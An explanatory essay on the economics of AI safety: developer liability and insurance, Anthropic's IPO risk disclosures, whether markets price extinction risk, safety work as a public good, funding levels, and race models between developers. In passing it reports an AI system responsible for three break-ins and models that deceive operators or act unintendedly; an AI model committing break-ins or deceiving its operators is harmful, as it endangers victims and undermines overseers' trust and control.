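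A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but the amounts are small. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which would cover 1/20,000 of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times. A year later George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in describing demand as strong, but his account is consistent with Shavell's model, since a company with $130 billion in cash has good reason to insure its own money, even if not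 the full losses of outsiders.

New companies are trying to fill the gap. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. AI insurers often set their terms by running a model through simulated tasks and counting its errors, which is in effect an outside audit. The audit may be worth more than the payout, because developers have few other commercial reasons to let outsiders inspect their systems. But an insurer will demand only as much safety as its own potential losses justify. With $50 million at stake, it would save an expected $400,000 if the developer in the example ran its $1 billion test.

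Bloomberg Law notes that some of the new insurance policies cover only a named model that the customer uses for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. Either kind could fail to cover agents that do something nobody intended.

Insurance might put pressure on executives personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors and officers because staff had reported a safety problem internally. Executives who feared losing their own savings might fix problems sooner, but they might also discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

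### What Anthropic told investors

Companies must disclose the risks to investors before selling shares to the American public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure included the usual business problems, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and lawsuits over harm that its models cause. Anthropic also warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for a catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that Anthropic might not be able to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

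Companies commonly publish long lists of risks when they go public, as the University of Florida finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. The passage on insurance is therefore not a forecast, but it agrees with what insurers say about themselves, and Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the point to potential investors.

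Anthropic wrote the warning for shareholders, who can lose no more than their investment. Outsiders would bear any harm beyond that, and a risk section does not have to estimate it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders, not people harmed by its models, can sue to enforce that duty.

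In a newspaper commentary, Marta Khomyn argues that disclosure works only when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it, and that with AI they can do neither. Anyone with a pension or an index fund owns shares that depend on AI, and selling them would not protect the owner from a worldwide catastrophe.

### Can investors bet on catastrophe?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to bet money on it. If they are right, signs of the danger should start to move prices before the catastrophe arrives, and they could profit by buying assets that are about to rise and selling those about to fall. Their success would give others a reason to take the rest of the forecast seriously. If they are unwilling to bet, or bet and lose, outsiders may reasonably suspect that the danger is smaller than they claim.

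This is a good objection for moderate harms, and markets already appear to price some of them. By September 2026, shares of the security company CrowdStrike had more than doubled in six months, partly because investors expected AI to make hacking more common. The Hindustan Times column on the AI apocalypse suggests another trade, buying contracts that pay out if small regional banks default, since smaller companies are easier to hack.

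The challenge fails for extinction. A contract that pays $1 million if everyone dies is worth nothing to its owner, however likely extinction is. Extinction risk also doesn't make an AI company's shares look worse than other investments. If an investor sees a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, she knows that her AI shares, government bonds, house and cash would all be worthless in that case. She can compare them only in the futures where she survives, and in many of those the shares do very well. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi likewise writes that Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically if the company kills everyone.

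Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that in September an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Two months later investors paid $83 a share for the company's stock, more than the $70 to $78 it had planned to charge, and the shares first traded publicly at $111.50. The buyers may have thought the estimate was wrong, but they could also have believed it and bought anyway.

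Extinction risk should, however, make people less willing to save. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea in 2023 to work out what investors expected of AI. Suppose a lender is content with 2% a year after inflation when she is certain to be repaid. If there is a 5% chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect, she will want about 7.4%, because 95% of $107.40 is roughly $102. Expectations of an AI-driven boom would also raise interest rates, since people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. High long-term interest rates would therefore suggest that investors expected AI to transform the world, for better or worse. At the time, the American government could borrow for 30 years at less than 2% above inflation. The economists concluded that investors expected neither extinction nor a boom within about three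 decades.

Their method avoids the problem that nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end. A trader who bets that interest rates will rise can take his profit as soon as other investors become worried. But he has to be right about other investors as well as about AI. If they stay calm until the final week, he will have held a losing position for years and will have only a few days to use his profit. A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret, because government borrowing and heavy spending on data centres can raise them. And rates from 2023 are weak evidence of what investors believe now, after several years of rapid progress in AI.

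Even if markets priced the risk of extinction perfectly, AI developers would not pay for the risk they create, because higher interest rates would cost a bakery as much as an AI company for each dollar borrowed. For smaller disasters, investors mark down a company's shares only by what the company itself might lose. Perfectly informed investors would cut their valuation of the developer with $50 billion by $0.5 billion because of its untested release, not by $10 billion. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats rogue AI as an operational risk that would reach investors through lawsuits and tighter regulation. That is a sensible way to value a share, but it leaves out harm that never leads to a lawsuit or new regulation. Cowen and his critics disagree about how large the risk is, and settling that would not change who bears the cost.

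Investors who own shares across the economy have reason to care about more than an AI developer's profits. If an AI disaster cost hospitals, banks and airlines $300 billion, a pension fund with shares in all of them would bear part of the loss, so it ought to want developers to take more care. But it could not force Anthropic to do so, because the company's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

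### Reputation and the fear of ruin

The judgment-proof problem looks much less serious if we count a large developer's whole value, not just its cash. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. If a disaster would wipe out all of that, an untested release with a 1% chance of disaster costs shareholders an expected $20 billion, and testing saves them $16 billion of that. They would want the test even if it cost ten times as much. The saving is twice the $8 billion of harm to outsiders that the test prevents, so fear of ruin could make a very valuable company more careful than a regulator would require.

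The economist Dean Baker thinks such ruin is likely. In *The Big Whine*, published in The National Memo, he imagines an AI system that destroys a bank's records or takes over a city's traffic lights. He argues that lawsuits would bankrupt the company responsible and that its executives might face prosecution. Its rivals would probably fail too, once investors understood the danger.

This is the best reason to doubt that large developers are reckless about disasters that do around $1 trillion of damage, but it is weaker for disasters that are much larger or much smaller. A pandemic that did $20 trillion of damage would cost a $2 trillion company at most a tenth of that. Small accidents seem to bring only a light reputational penalty. After Anthropic found that its own AI was responsible for three break-ins, investors still paid more than the planned price for its shares. They might have paid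 even more without the break-ins, but any penalty was too small to spoil the sale.

Fear of ruin also depends on people finding out whose model caused the disaster, which they may never do if a criminal used it anonymously. This fear would weaken if developers expected a rescue, and some industry officials have already called for the US government to cover part of their liability. A high share price also raises the cost of delay as well as the cost of disaster. If testing delayed a release long enough to cut the company's value by 1%, shareholders would lose $20 billion, more than the $16 billion they would gain from the test.

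Developers also share a reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If Baker is right that one company's disaster would ruin its rivals, each company's precautions also protect its rivals' shareholders, but it has no financial reason to count that benefit. A developer that expects a rival's carelessness to ruin it sooner or later also gains less from being careful itself.

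Some developers may take care for reasons unrelated to their share price. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The founders' voting control makes that promise easier to keep, since impatient shareholders cannot overrule them, but also makes the promise hard for outsiders to enforce. After reading the filing, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

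## Which kinds of AI safety work are public goods

A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing legal cases can charge law firms more for it. If the same developer publishes a way to test whether a model will deceive its operators, every rival can use the method without paying. Both count as safety work, but the developer collects most of the value of the fix and little of the value of the test, so competition for customers gives it much less reason to develop the test.

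### Applying the two tests

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses the standard definition of a public good as non-rival and non-excludable. It calls a public good global when its benefits reach the whole world, as with a stable climate or a low risk of world-scale war. The report distinguishes the good itself, such as safe and controllable AI, from the tools that help supply it, which may be rival or excludable.

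| Safety work | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier exclude non-payers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a paid product | Barely | Yes |
| Research findings | No | Only until publication |
| Methods for testing models | No | Only until publication |
| Particular test questions | Yes, if models train on them | Only until publication |
| Incident reports | No | Only until publication |
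| Shared standards | No | Rarely |
| Free software patches | No | No |
| Early warning of an epidemic | No | Only until the announcement |
| Absence of a catastrophe | No | No |

Reliability is not a public good, because a developer can cut off anyone who stops paying.

A published research finding is a public good because one laboratory can use it without leaving less for others. Research inputs such as computing power, funding and skilled researchers are not public goods because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, they are both rival and excludable.

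Publishing a safety test's questions can make the test less useful, because the questions may end up in the data developers use to train their next models. Those models may then pass the test without being any safer. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the method, which anyone can then copy, and keeping the questions secret.

An incident report lets other developers look for the same fault, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face break-in. Such a report costs little to write, and the obstacle is that disclosure can bring its author lawsuits and bad publicity. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report that the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government body, ordered mechanisms for incident reporting at its first meeting in October. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities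 in Congress might support compulsory reports to Congress. Those reports would help other developers only if Congress passed on what it learned.

Anyone can follow a published safety standard, and it often becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, because their results can then be compared. But each company pays for its own compliance, so a good standard can exist for years without improving safety.

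Some defences protect society against AI without changing the AI itself. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. A corrected version of PHP is free and can protect a million sites as easily as one. Similarly, if officials detect a new virus in one city's sewage and stop the outbreak, people in the next city benefit whether or not they paid for the surveillance. Protective masks are rival, since two people cannot wear the same one, but each mask also protects people near the wearer.

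The absence of a catastrophe is the purest public good that AI safety work can provide. If a developer prevents an AI-made pandemic, nobody can sell that safety to some people and withhold it from their neighbours.

Most other kinds of safety work become public goods only when someone publishes the results. Supply can therefore fall short because nobody does the work, or because a developer does it and keeps the results secret. Funding helps get the work done, but secrecy calls for requiring developers to disclose their results or rewarding them when they do.

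### Paying for a shared test

Suppose a new testing method would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $30 million. Together they would save $300 million, but none will pay $100 million to save $30 million. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $10 million and saves a net $20 million.

Four developers could fund the method on their own by paying $25 million each, and each would still gain $5 million. The other six would gain $30 million each without paying. Every developer would rather be one of those six, so each has a reason to claim that the method is of little use to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this kind of free riding among the obstacles to collective investment in safety.

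Now suppose that the method would also prevent $2 billion of expected harm to the public, which brings the total benefit to $2.3 billion.

| Who decides | Benefit counted | Pays for a $100m method? | Pays for a $500m method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $30m | No | No |
| All ten developers together | $300m | Yes | No |
| A government that counts everyone | $2.3bn | Yes | Yes |

If a safety method is worth $2.3 billion in total, and ten developers share $300 million of that equally, each developer gains $30 million, or 1.3% of the total. Even if the ten cooperated perfectly, they would spend no more than $300 million on the method. An industry consortium can stop developers from free riding on one another, but it has no financial reason to account for harm to the public.

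Developers already share some costs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a joint fund that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. The fund had over $10 million, about a tenth of the price of the method in the example. Its grants have paid for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

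In the example, one successful project serves everybody. Other safety work depends on effort from every developer, and that changes both the incentive to free ride and the remedy. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual efforts *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ can combine into the amount *X* that everyone enjoys:

Sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

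Weakest link: *X* = the smallest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ

Best shot: *X* = the largest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ

Suppose full protection from some danger is worth $30 million to each of ten developers and requires each to spend $20 million. Together they would spend $200 million to gain $300 million. If protection grows in proportion to total spending, each developer's $20 million buys a tenth of the protection, which is worth only $3 million to that developer, so nobody pays.

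The incentive is different if the danger is that thieves will steal a powerful model from whichever developer guards it worst. If the other nine have paid for good security, the tenth gets the full $30 million of protection by spending its $20 million, and it cannot free ride on the others. But if even one of the nine has not paid, the tenth would waste its money by paying. So either everyone pays or nobody does, and in either case no developer can gain by changing only its own decision.

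Free riding is most likely with best-shot goods, because a second success adds nothing. Even a developer that would gain $150 million from a method that costs $100 million to develop might wait, hoping that a rival will develop it first.

Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall tends to be considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed this ranking. The players chose in turn, which makes a weakest-link game easier if later players can see that earlier ones have contributed. AI developers cannot easily inspect one another's security, so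 they may find it harder to reach the outcome in which everyone contributes.

Most real goods fall between these cases. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats weakest link and best shot as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker-link" goods, where a careless member reduces everyone's protection but doesn't destroy it.

The record of AI incidents is roughly the sum of what developers contribute, since each developer's reports add to what the others know. Much of the work of building assessment standards adds up in the same way, and Blomquist and colleagues compare it to phasing out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Shared funding, in which each party pays into a common budget, suits these public goods. Participation has to be broad, because otherwise developers may move to countries with looser requirements.

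A new technique for proving mathematically that software behaves as intended would be a best-shot good, because it needs one willing sponsor rather than contributions from everyone. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a larger effort, an international Safety Project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. A sponsor should often back several teams, because nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. If three teams each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%.

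Preventing a catastrophe is closer to a weakest-link good whenever any one developer's system could cause it. The natural remedy is to set minimum standards and help developers or countries that cannot meet them. This help can be cheap for the others. If nine developers have paid for security and the tenth cannot afford the $20 million it needs, the nine can cover that for about $2.2 million each, and each gains protection worth $30 million. The drawback is that a developer may then claim it cannot afford security when it can.

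Such help may be valuable in China. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work there has almost no funding, partly because Chinese law makes it hard for philanthropists to fund independent organisations. This leaves few outsiders to check on Chinese developers, though it doesn't show that those developers are careless, since they and the government can do safety work themselves.

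Separate efforts can combine differently at different stages of the same defence. Finding and correcting a flaw in PHP is a best-shot task, because one team can do it for everyone. Installing the correction is closer to a sum, because each site that installs it gives attackers one fewer target. A network that shares passwords across all its machines is a weakest-link case, because one unpatched machine can expose the rest.

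### Why governments may underinvest too

Governments could pay for AI safety out of taxes, as they do for defence. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, argued in a May 2026 lecture that societies still spend too little on reducing the risk of extinction. He calls the survival of the species a global public good in the published text, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). If one country pays to reduce the risk, every country benefits, so each government has a reason to hope that others will pay.

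In Leigh's simple model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, *A*, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, *D*. For AI, *A* includes more powerful and autonomous models, while *D* includes alignment research, testing and monitoring. A company that adds to *A* can keep much of the profit, but the gains from adding to *D* go largely to rivals and future generations. The economy therefore produces too much capability relative to defence.

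Leigh adds three reasons that don't depend on free riding between countries. People not yet born cannot vote or pay for protection, officials may underestimate a danger that has no long record, and voters rarely reward a government for preventing a disaster. He also sees attention to extinction risk as a public-good problem, because a voter who spends months studying the risk has almost no influence over it.

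His argument explains why spending might fall short, but it does not measure the shortfall, which depends on how much should be spent. The point about missing records is weaker than the others because sparse evidence can make an estimate too high as easily as too low.

Free riding is a smaller obstacle for large countries. A country whose citizens would receive a tenth of the $2 billion public benefit in the example would gain $200 million from a method that costs $100 million, enough to justify paying for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to states in this position. But they warn that powerful states acting alone may also set off a race that undoes part of the benefit.

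Britain already pays for safety work that benefits other countries. In October 2026 its government announced an extra £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release. It promised another £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This spending is hard to reconcile with pure free riding, but both Leigh's critics and supporters would expect it from a country that thinks its own citizens are in danger.

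### Who pays for AI safety

Charitable spending on AI safety seems to have roughly tripled in 2026. The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of the main philanthropic funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and money that one funder gives to another can appear twice.

| Source of money | Amount | What the figure counts |
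|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn, 2026 | Expected commitments to technical safety, security and training or supporting people in the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350m, 2026 | An estimate that doubles the first half-year's giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m, 2026 | An estimate that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| British government | £120m | Extra money for the AI Security Institute |
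| Venture investors | About $268m | Shares in safety start-ups |
| Developers' joint fund | Over $10m | Total funding, including philanthropists' contributions |

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest charitable funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 under the headings in the table, with biosecurity counted separately. A commitment can cover several years of spending, as with its three-year, $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI.

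Press reports also give a larger figure of $2 billion for Coefficient's giving in 2026, but it covers all causes. About half goes to global health charities, according to The Next Web. That would leave about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity and farm animals together. This is less than Coefficient's own figures imply, so either the press figure is out of date or it counts payments rather than commitments.

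Government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, which is also the source of the venture capital figure. Charitable giving has since grown so fast that the order may have reversed. Venture capital investors, unlike grantmakers, expect a financial return, so they favour safety work that can be sold.

The largest gap in these figures is what developers spend on safety in their own laboratories. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI companies are "investing substantial resources" in model safety, but he gives no amount. Without that amount, these figures cannot show how far developers fall short.

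The expected charitable total of $1.8 billion is small compared with the cost of building AI. It is under 3% of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic alone had to pay for purchases and leases within a year. But the comparison is crude, because safety research may need much less computing power than training a new model, and some of the computing Anthropic buys will go to safety.

More money might not quickly produce much more safety work. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of staff is the main limit on its own impact. However, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that nearly all the big donors have been in the field for years, and that AI's growing prominence has brought in few new ones. One explanation is that other wealthy people, who also want to survive, are free riding, though some may think the danger is small.

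Much of this money also depends on how well AI companies do. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, for all causes. The Next Web warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI just as the case for checking it grew stronger. One commenter cited in Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) was less worried, and thought safety funding might be worth much less after an AI crash. That is plausible if a crash halts progress, but models already in use could still do harm.

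### Safety work that developers supply anyway

Developers publish a good deal of safety research without any subsidy. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts too little research rather than none. In the example, each developer would pay for any method that cost less than $30 million, and could publish the result for little more. Projects that cost more than $30 million but less than the $2.3 billion they are worth would go unfunded.

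Voluntary publication can still produce a lot of safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. Laboratories and universities presumably pay for much of this work themselves, though some funding may be missing from the data. They gain recruits and prestige from it, and many researchers want to publish. These rewards are weaker when a paper shows that the company's own best-selling model is dangerous.

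Some safety work also makes money directly. A testing company could develop the $100 million method, keep it secret and charge each of the ten developers $15 million. The company would earn $50 million in profit, and each developer would be $15 million better off. The method would be a club good, and the market would have solved the developers' free-rider problem. ChinaTalk describes Chinese companies that are trying to make safety profitable by selling it as a service.

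Selling the method creates two problems. The testing company will not count the $2 billion benefit to the public, so it would not develop a method that cost $500 million. The developers least interested in safety are also the least likely to buy the method, which is especially damaging for weakest-link goods. A government could reduce both problems by buying the method and giving it away, or by requiring every developer to use it.

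### Where the label misleads

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could lead everyone to expect developers to give away their safety advances, and that developers may then make fewer of them. The testing company in the example would not spend $100 million on a method it expected to have to share for free. A government that wants the company to publish the method should therefore pay for the work or buy the result.

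Calling safety work a public good affects who seems obliged to pay for it, and can obscure the responsibility of the few developers and states that create most of the danger. Taxpayers may reasonably fund a testing method that protects them without also paying for a developer's failure to monitor its own agents.

Poorer countries have a further reason for suspicion, because uniform safety rules could slow their access to AI built mostly by richer countries. In climate negotiations, similar fears led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under that principle, countries where developers train frontier models would have greater obligations, while other countries would get help and a say in the rules.

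The hardest problem is that some safety work also makes AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Shutdown mechanisms, monitoring tools and incident response plans are fairly easy to separate from capability research, but reliability improvements are harder to separate because they also make a system more useful. Some methods of supervising advanced AI may also improve its general abilities. Companies can exploit this overlap by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety research.

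When a published finding advances capabilities, the harm can spread as widely as the benefits. If publishing the testing method produced $2.3 billion in benefits but also sped up development enough to add $3 billion of expected harm, the world would be $0.7 billion worse off, before counting the cost of the work. The method would still be non-rival and non-excludable. A funder therefore has to estimate whether a project will do more good than harm, as well as who can use its results.

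The model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that committing computing power to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities. In the simulations in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), developers respond to more effective safety research by racing faster, which offsets 26–34% of the safety gain.

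*AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety measures can do harm if they postpone an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful. It compares this to a rock climber who is certain to fall and would be better off without chalk, because a firmer grip only lets her fall from higher up. Suppose a failure would do $1 billion of damage now, or $10 billion once a safety measure had allowed the system to grow. If failure is certain either way, the measure adds $9 billion of damage. If the measure has a 95% chance of preventing failure altogether, it cuts expected damage from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. The measure is worth having here only if that chance is above 90%.

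## Competition between developers and between states

Even without a rival, the developer in the testing example skipped a $1 billion test that would have prevented $8 billion of expected harm. A rival gives it another reason to skip the test, because customers could go to the rival during the delay. Competition can also leave developers with less safety than they want. Each might gladly test if the others did, but release an untested system because it expects that they won't.

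### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a release for testing. The table shows what they would earn, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 5 each | 1 for the developer, 7 for the rival |
| **Developer skips the test** | 7 for the developer, 1 for the rival | 2 each |

If the rival tests, the developer earns 7 by skipping and 5 by testing. If the rival skips, the developer earns 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Skipping is better either way, so both skip and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

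Now suppose a developer that releases alone earns only 4 instead of 7, perhaps because many customers wait for the tested product. Testing is now the better reply to a rival that tests, though skipping is still the better reply to one that skips. This is an assurance game, in which both developers may test or both may skip, depending on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, a developer will test if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so.

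The two games need different remedies. Suppose one developer decides first and the other can see its choice. In the assurance game, the first developer tests because it knows its rival will then test too, for a payoff of 5 rather than 4. Reliable inspection is therefore enough to get both to test. It isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rival would see the test, skip its own and get a payoff of 7, so the first developer doesn't test either.

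Solving the prisoner's dilemma therefore requires a penalty. A fine of 3 for skipping reduces the 7 to 4 and the 2 to –1, so testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Any fine above 2 would work if inspectors caught every skipped test. If they caught only half, the fine would have to exceed 4. Deterrence thus depends on both the penalty and the ability to detect skipped tests.

Developers that compete repeatedly can sometimes deter each other from skipping tests by threatening punishment. Suppose each promises to test until the other skips, and never to test again after that. A developer that cheats gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round, so the promise holds if there is always at least a 40% chance of another round. But the developers must be able to detect cheating, and no single release can be valuable enough to end the contest. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible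 AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warns that a sudden leap in capability would make the race more like a game played once.

They list five conditions that help companies cooperate, and four of them each correspond to a number in the table. A larger shared gain from cooperation raises the 5, and a smaller reward for cheating lowers the 7. Better protection against a rival's cheating raises the 1, and a worse result when everyone cheats lowers the 2. The fifth condition is trust, which helps in a single round only once the 7 has fallen below 5. Protection can partly replace trust. In the assurance game, a developer that earned 1.9 instead of 1 for testing alone would test even if it thought its rival was only 10% likely to test too.

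Drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. On this view, competition in AI is dangerous mainly because nothing yet enforces a minimum standard of safety.

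### How much does coming first pay?

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when competition leads to early release. In their model, two firms can each release a system now or spend a period testing it. Either system may be unsafe, and the more similar the firms' technologies are, the more likely it is that both systems are safe or both are unsafe. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, while testing may miss the danger. A firm whose system proves unsafe pays for part of the damage and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

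The model can produce both games. Suppose the two firms use the same technology, which has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The market for a safe system is worth $10 billion a year, and a disaster causes $50 billion in damages, which the firms split if both have released. Testing takes one of the two years and always detects a danger.

| | First firm keeps 80% of the market | First firm keeps 70% of the market |
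|---|---|---|
| Both test | $4bn each | $4bn each |
| Neither tests | $3bn each | $3bn each |
| Only one tests: the firm that tests | $1.6bn | $2.4bn |
| Only one tests: the firm that releases at once | $4.4bn | $3.6bn |

A firm that releases alone has an 80% chance of earning $10 billion in the first year and a 20% chance of losing $50 billion, so it expects to lose $2 billion. If it keeps 80% of the market, it expects to earn $6.4 billion in the second year, for a total of $4.4 billion. That is more than the $4 billion it would earn if both firms tested, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it keeps only 70%, its expected total falls to $3.6 billion and the firms are in an assurance game. Both may still release early because each fears that the other will, which Choi and colleagues describe as a race driven by fear of missing out.

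They also find that similar technologies make a race more likely. Early release protects a firm's market share only if its rival's system is safe too, because otherwise the rival would have nothing to sell. When both firms build on the same methods, one firm's success makes it more likely that the other will soon be a competitor.

Firms can also wait too long. Suppose the chance of danger is 25%, testing reveals nothing, and the first firm keeps only 60% of the market. If both release, each expects to gain $1.25 billion over the two years. But letting the rival go first is worth $3 billion, because the firm that waits can see whether the system is safe and enter only if it is. The rival would lose $0.5 billion by going first, so neither firm releases and both earn nothing. Each is trying to free ride on the information from the other's release, much as a firm might wait for a rival to pay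 for a shared testing method.

The firms lose money by waiting, but the public may not lose anything. If a disaster would do far more than $50 billion of damage, outsiders are better off when both firms hold back. The example does not apply to extinction, because the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm.

The size of the first developer's advantage is uncertain. Choi and colleagues point to three sources of advantage: users' data, which helps a developer improve its system; the difficulty of switching once an assistant has learned its user's habits; and the use of AI to develop the next AI. However, Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in many industries this outweighs the advantage of being first.

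Recent leads in AI have often been short. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that o1 helped OpenAI's rivals simply by proving that the approach worked. It adds that Anthropic caught three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model and train their own models on them.

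If imitation is this quick, a developer gains less by skipping a test, and the race looks more like an assurance game. The main exception would be AI that improves itself so fast that a lead of a few months keeps growing. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because chips and electricity would limit it. But a developer that expects it has good reason to value being first much more than past releases would suggest.

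### What happens when more developers join

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. In their model, a team's chance of building the first powerful AI rises with its skill and falls with the care it takes, and the winner's care determines the chance of disaster. They found that the danger can increase with more teams, greater hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better knowledge of one another's progress.

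*Information Hazards in AI Races* revisits that last result and finds that information about rivals' progress can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Developers that discover they are far apart compete less, since the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the others have little chance of catching up. Developers that discover they are close together take less care over safety. The greater risk may come from those who fall behind, because *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that trailing led participants to take less care. Publishing every developer's progress could therefore make a close race more dangerous, while publishing their safety tests would not have this drawback.

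*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to end in disaster.

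One explanation is that a firm's safety work protects its own system, which matters only if that firm wins. If two equal firms are racing, each firm's safety work has a 50% chance of being useful. With ten equal firms, the chance is 10%, but speed still helps each firm win.

When more than a certain number of firms are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still be exposed to a disaster caused by its rivals. Giving each firm more resources makes disaster less likely below that number, because the firm spends enough of them on safety, but more likely above it. A tax or limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when many firms are competing and increase it when only a few are.

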